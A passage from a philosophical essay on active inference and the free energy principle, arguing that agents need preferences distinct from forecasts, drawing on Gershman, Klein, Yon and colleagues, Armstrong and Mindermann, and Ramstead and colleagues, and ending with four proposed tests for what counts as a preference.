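A patient with a serious illness expects to get worse but hopes to recover. Suppose the chance of recovery is 0.05 and a new drug would raise it to 0.08. The patient makes a will because decline is likely, and takes the drug because they want to recover.

No single distribution explains why the patient would both take the drug and make a will. If the patient's only probability for recovery is the accurate 0.05, recovery is the surprising outcome and the drug raises expected surprise from 0.20 to 0.29 nats, so a patient who minimised surprise would refuse it. If the probability is instead fixed at 0.9, the patient has a reason to take the drug but little reason to make a will.

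*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) raises the same difficulty with a different case. Someone born into poverty may think it very likely that they will lack basic goods, but that doesn't give the lack a high utility. Gershman writes the disputed assumption as u(o) = ln p(o|π), which makes the utility of an observation its log probability under the policy π. If p(o|π) is literally the forecast for that policy, the policy's expected utility is minus the entropy of the forecast. The hut robot would then rate a furnace that always makes the hut warm the same as an open door that always makes it cold, and would prefer either to the stove.

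The standard reply is that the preference distribution is separate from the forecast. If the target probability of recovery is set separately at 0.99, taking the drug raises the patient's expected log probability from −4.38 to −4.24, while the forecast of 0.08 still gives the patient a reason to make a will. This fully answers the objection, but it means accepting that the agent has two distributions with different functions. Gershman accordingly says the theory may be a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory, as long as the theorist is free to choose probabilities that reflect the utilities.

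According to Gershman, an assumption about evolution makes the probabilities more than notation. The assumption is that evolution has equipped us to believe bad states are improbable, because our ancestors would have had fewer children if they had spent much time in them. Gershman leaves open whether this is reasonable. It is least convincing for harms that come after people have raised their children. For example, arthritis in old age is unwelcome, but most people know it is common.

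Gershman adds that the theory could still make predictions of its own. If the brain works with probabilities, it might carry out the calculation differently, or approximate it in ways that lead to characteristic mistakes. Finding such differences or mistakes would show that the brain represents its goals as probabilities, but not that it has no goals apart from its forecasts.

### Knowing where your hand is

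Ordinary movement raises a problem similar to that of the hoping patient. In active inference, a person moves a hand by predicting that it is already somewhere else, and reflexes then make the prediction true. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug.

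The difficulty comes from precision, which they describe as zero-sum, because giving a prediction more weight means giving the senses less. Suppose the mug is 40 centimetres from the hand, and the brain estimates the hand's position as a weighted average of the predicted and sensed positions. With 90% of the weight on the prediction, the person will perceive the hand as 36 centimetres along its path before it has moved. If someone then nudges the arm by 5 centimetres, the estimate changes by only half a centimetre. Putting 90% of the weight on the senses makes the estimate much more accurate, but leaves the prediction with too little weight to drive the movement.

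Proponents accept part of this consequence and hold that people pay less attention to the sensations from a movement while making it. But people who reach for an object can see their hand drift off course and correct it. *Active inference and speech motor control* treats this as a problem for theories of speech too, since speakers monitor and correct themselves as they talk. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, notes that on most versions of the theory, people perceive whatever their best current hypothesis predicts. Taken literally, this means that people act because they hallucinate the goal and move towards it. If the predictions were about actions rather than states, the theory would avoid this result, because people could then see both the problem and their progress accurately.

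Yon and colleagues suggest a similar repair. In some recent models, an agent has one set of predictions about the state of the world and another about actions it could take, which might serve as something like beliefs and desires. They would welcome this step, but point out that it brings back the distinction between beliefs and desires that the theory was supposed to remove. They accept that parts of the nervous system, such as spinal reflexes, could work with a single signal, but they object to a brain in which no level separates where the hand is from where it should go.

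### What desires explain

Another argument for keeping desires is that they explain actions. We would ordinarily say that a hungry rat presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing will produce some. If we leave out desires, we have to say that the rat presses because it expects itself to press, since it expects not to be hungry later. Friston has called this view of the mind, which has no goals, rewards or drives, a desert landscape.

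Yon and colleagues argue that a theory with only predictions makes some disorders hard to explain. People with drug addictions can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. These cases are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because it can include both "I will take the drug" and "I won't enjoy it" as predictions about different things. Someone who expects to relapse and wants not to is a harder case for the theory, because the expectation and the wish are about the same event.

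Junker and colleagues also raise the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it can't choose. They argue that if two actions have equally precise predictions, nothing in the optimistic theory can favour either one. Some philosophers think the ass needs an intention, a separate state that settles on one bale for no particular reason. But an expected utility maximiser faces the same tie, so adding desires doesn't solve the puzzle. Junker and colleagues also argue that random noise can't break the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. But noise can affect the animal's choice without changing how attractive it finds the bales, as when a person decides by tossing a coin.

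Klein objects that a theory with only one kind of state looks simple, but its predictions must then contain all the information that desires would otherwise carry. *What do predictive coders want?* compares this to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can have very few parts and still run any program. A machine with fewer parts needs more complicated inputs, so its simplicity is no reason to think that the mind works like one. Klein concludes that existing attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone either don't fit the evidence or need too much computation.

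An unpublished letter by Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, applies similar reasoning to speed. In standard versions of the theory, only prediction errors travel up through the brain. If you open your front door and find an elephant, a very brief error signal will indicate only that the higher levels guessed wrong, and they will have to guess again. Klein compares this to a parent suggesting one snack after another to a fussy toddler. With twenty possible snacks, finding the right one takes about ten guesses on average. An error signal detailed enough to identify the elephant at once would take as much capacity as describing it. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some tasks, such as controlling movement and learning from rewards, but objects to assuming that they must work for all tasks.

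Clark thinks that a single kind of state, prediction, can serve as both belief and desire. As Junker and colleagues describe the view, wanting to drink coffee is a prediction of what one would observe after acting in a certain way. It resembles a belief because it concerns the consequences of an action, and a desire because it helps to bring them about. Desires then differ from other predictions in their precision and the periods of time they cover. This may describe well how some desires work in the brain, but it explains the hoping patient only if the prediction of recovery can drive action while the patient's honest estimate of its probability stays at 0.08. Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing cannot explain everything that agents do with only one kind of state.

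### Distributions that fit anything

Another objection is that preference distributions are too easy to find. Suppose someone watches the hut robot for a year and sets its target equal to the forecast for whatever it did. If the robot did nothing, the target for warm is 0.3. If it lit the stove every day, the target is 0.8, and if it tossed a coin each morning to decide, the target is 0.55. The divergence is zero in every case, so the robot has matched its "preferences" perfectly. Because a target chosen this way would fit any behaviour, it doesn't explain what the robot did.

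Utility functions have the same weakness, because one can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. Gottwald and Braun note that economists usually guard against this with axioms strong enough for an observer to identify the utilities. For example, the axioms may rule out history or context affecting a choice. If a theorist relaxes the idea of utility until it is something like a log probability, utilities can explain arbitrary behaviour, just as probability distributions can.

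Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's preferences. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. A robot that leaves its stove unlit might be a competent planner that wants a cold hut. It might also want a warm hut and always choose the worst available action, or it might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. They proved that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of these absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

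Even if agents plan well, the same choices can fit different beliefs and values, as with the hiker's bets on rain. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a forum post, imagines two donors to research on AI alignment. April thinks the research has a 10% chance of working and would then be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks the chance is 0.001% and the benefit 100 trillion lives. Both therefore put the expected benefit at a billion lives, so they fund the same projects. But if they were offered a bet that wins 20 dollars if the research works and loses 1 dollar if it doesn't, April would accept and Autumn would refuse, as long as a dollar is worth the same to them in either case.

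This suggests the best reply to the emptiness objection, which is to fix the outcomes and the decision rule in advance and then use some choices to predict others. If a matching robot prefers the stove, which warms the hut 80% of the time, to a furnace that never fails, it must also prefer a heater that works 90% of the time to the furnace, whatever its target is. The divergence falls as the chance of warmth approaches the target and rises beyond it, so the middle option cannot be the worst of the three. A robot that chose the stove over the furnace, and the furnace over the heater, would not be matching any target for warm and cold.

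The reply succeeds only if the theorist then accepts that the robot isn't matching. Someone could instead add the heater's noise to the list of outcomes and find a new target that fits. An observer who can open the robot up could run a better test by changing its stored 0.9 to 0.1. If the robot then stops lighting the stove but its forecasts stay the same, the number functions as a preference, no matter how many other explanations fit the behaviour.

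This kind of evidence is missing when a theorist applies the free energy principle to everything that exists. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. If it describes a mechanism, it might rule out goals and desires. If it only means that we can redescribe a system as minimising free energy, then rocks, oil drops and people could all satisfy it through completely different mechanisms, some of which could include desires. Klein makes the more general point in a letter: describing a phenomenon with great mathematical precision doesn't show that one has found the mechanism.

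### A model that the agent enacts

Some proponents of active inference would reject the idea of looking inside the agent for its preference distribution. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) distinguish an organism's best guess about what is causing its sensations from its generative model, though other writers often conflate the two. They hold that the organism's internal states encode the best guess, but that nothing in the brain encodes the generative model. The organism enacts the model, meaning that its adaptive behaviour brings about the relationships between actions, states and observations that the model describes.

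Ramstead and colleagues call a generative model a normative model, which describes how things should be for a particular kind of creature. On this reading, the model isn't a forecast, and they think it enables survival rather than tracking truth. Much of what it covers, such as a movement of the hand, doesn't exist until the organism acts, so the model has the direction of fit of a desire. This reading also suggests how a bacterium could have aims without storing a description of them.

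However, this brings back the emptiness objection. If behaviour itself constitutes the model, nobody can check whether the model is there by looking inside the organism. Ramstead and colleagues limit the claim to adaptive behaviour, which excludes a smoking habit, for example. But then we need a standard for what is adaptive before we can say what the model is. If that standard is survival, it comes from biology rather than from the organism's probabilities, and it makes a hunger strike hard to count as something the striker prefers.

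They support their reading with Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, according to which a system can control another effectively only if it is a model of that other system. The theorem concerns what control requires and does not specify its aim. For example, a robot needs to know how its stove heats the hut whether it aims to keep the hut warm or cold.

The enactive reading is most plausible for the regular activities that keep an organism alive, because these recur often enough to form a pattern. It is less plausible for a person's decision about whether to move to a country they have never visited, because no past behaviour enacts a preference about that country. The theorist therefore has to appeal to something the person brings to the decision.

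### Four tests for a preference

These arguments suggest some practical tests for whether a distribution is an agent's preference:

1. It resists contrary evidence. An agent that wants an outcome should go on wanting it after learning that it rarely happens. News that the water is contaminated can change which drink a person seeks, but not whether they want to stay healthy.
2. It ranks options that the agent has never met.
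3. It guides means to ends. If the usual route is blocked, the agent takes another that it expects to lead to the same outcome.
4. It is open to frustration. The world can fail to match it for a long time, and by the agent's own standard this still counts as failure.

| | Resists evidence | Ranks new options | Guides means | Open to frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a fixed, separate target | Yes | If they are on its list | Yes | Yes |
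| Agent that learns its preferences by counting | Only for a time | Only as equals | Yes | Only for a time |
| SMiRL agent, for particular states | No | By likeness to familiar states | Yes | Only for a time |
| Language model choosing between described outcomes | Unclear | Yes | Sometimes | Unclear |
| Stone | No | No | No | No |

The robot has the strongest case for having preferences, but they are narrow. It can rank a warm reading it has never seen, because "warm" is on its list of outcomes, but it has no preferences about music. The stone may be intact nearly all the time, but it does nothing to avoid the hammer, and once it is broken, nothing in it marks the change as a failure.

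The hole-seeking agents come close to having preferences, since they find their way to the hole and would go around an obstacle. But they can't go on wanting what they no longer get. If someone filled in the hole, an agent with counts of 6 for holes and 1 for frisbees would prefer frisbees after only six trips to a frisbee. Junker and colleagues make a similar point about a diner who keeps a tally of meals and concludes that spaghetti must be their favourite. Such a diner will always like and expect the same dish, whereas a real diner can judge a new dish after one bite and can tire of an old one.

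Forced choices show mainly that a language model can rank outcomes, including many that have never happened. It is less certain whether the ranking guides what the model does, since even the largest models often departed from it when they answered open questions. Applying the other two tests would require a long task in which an outcome the model had chosen repeatedly failed to occur, to see whether the model kept trying to bring it about.

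Whether a SMiRL agent passes the four tests depends on which preference one is testing. The agent has no lasting attachment to any particular arrangement of Tetris blocks, because its record starts empty in each episode and fills with whatever happens. But its general preference for familiar states passes all four. That preference persists however chaotic the game becomes, applies to boards the agent has never seen, leads it to accept surprises now for calm later, and goes unsatisfied in a game it can't control. The researchers wrote this preference into the reward, and the agent could not have acquired it by learning to predict Tetris.
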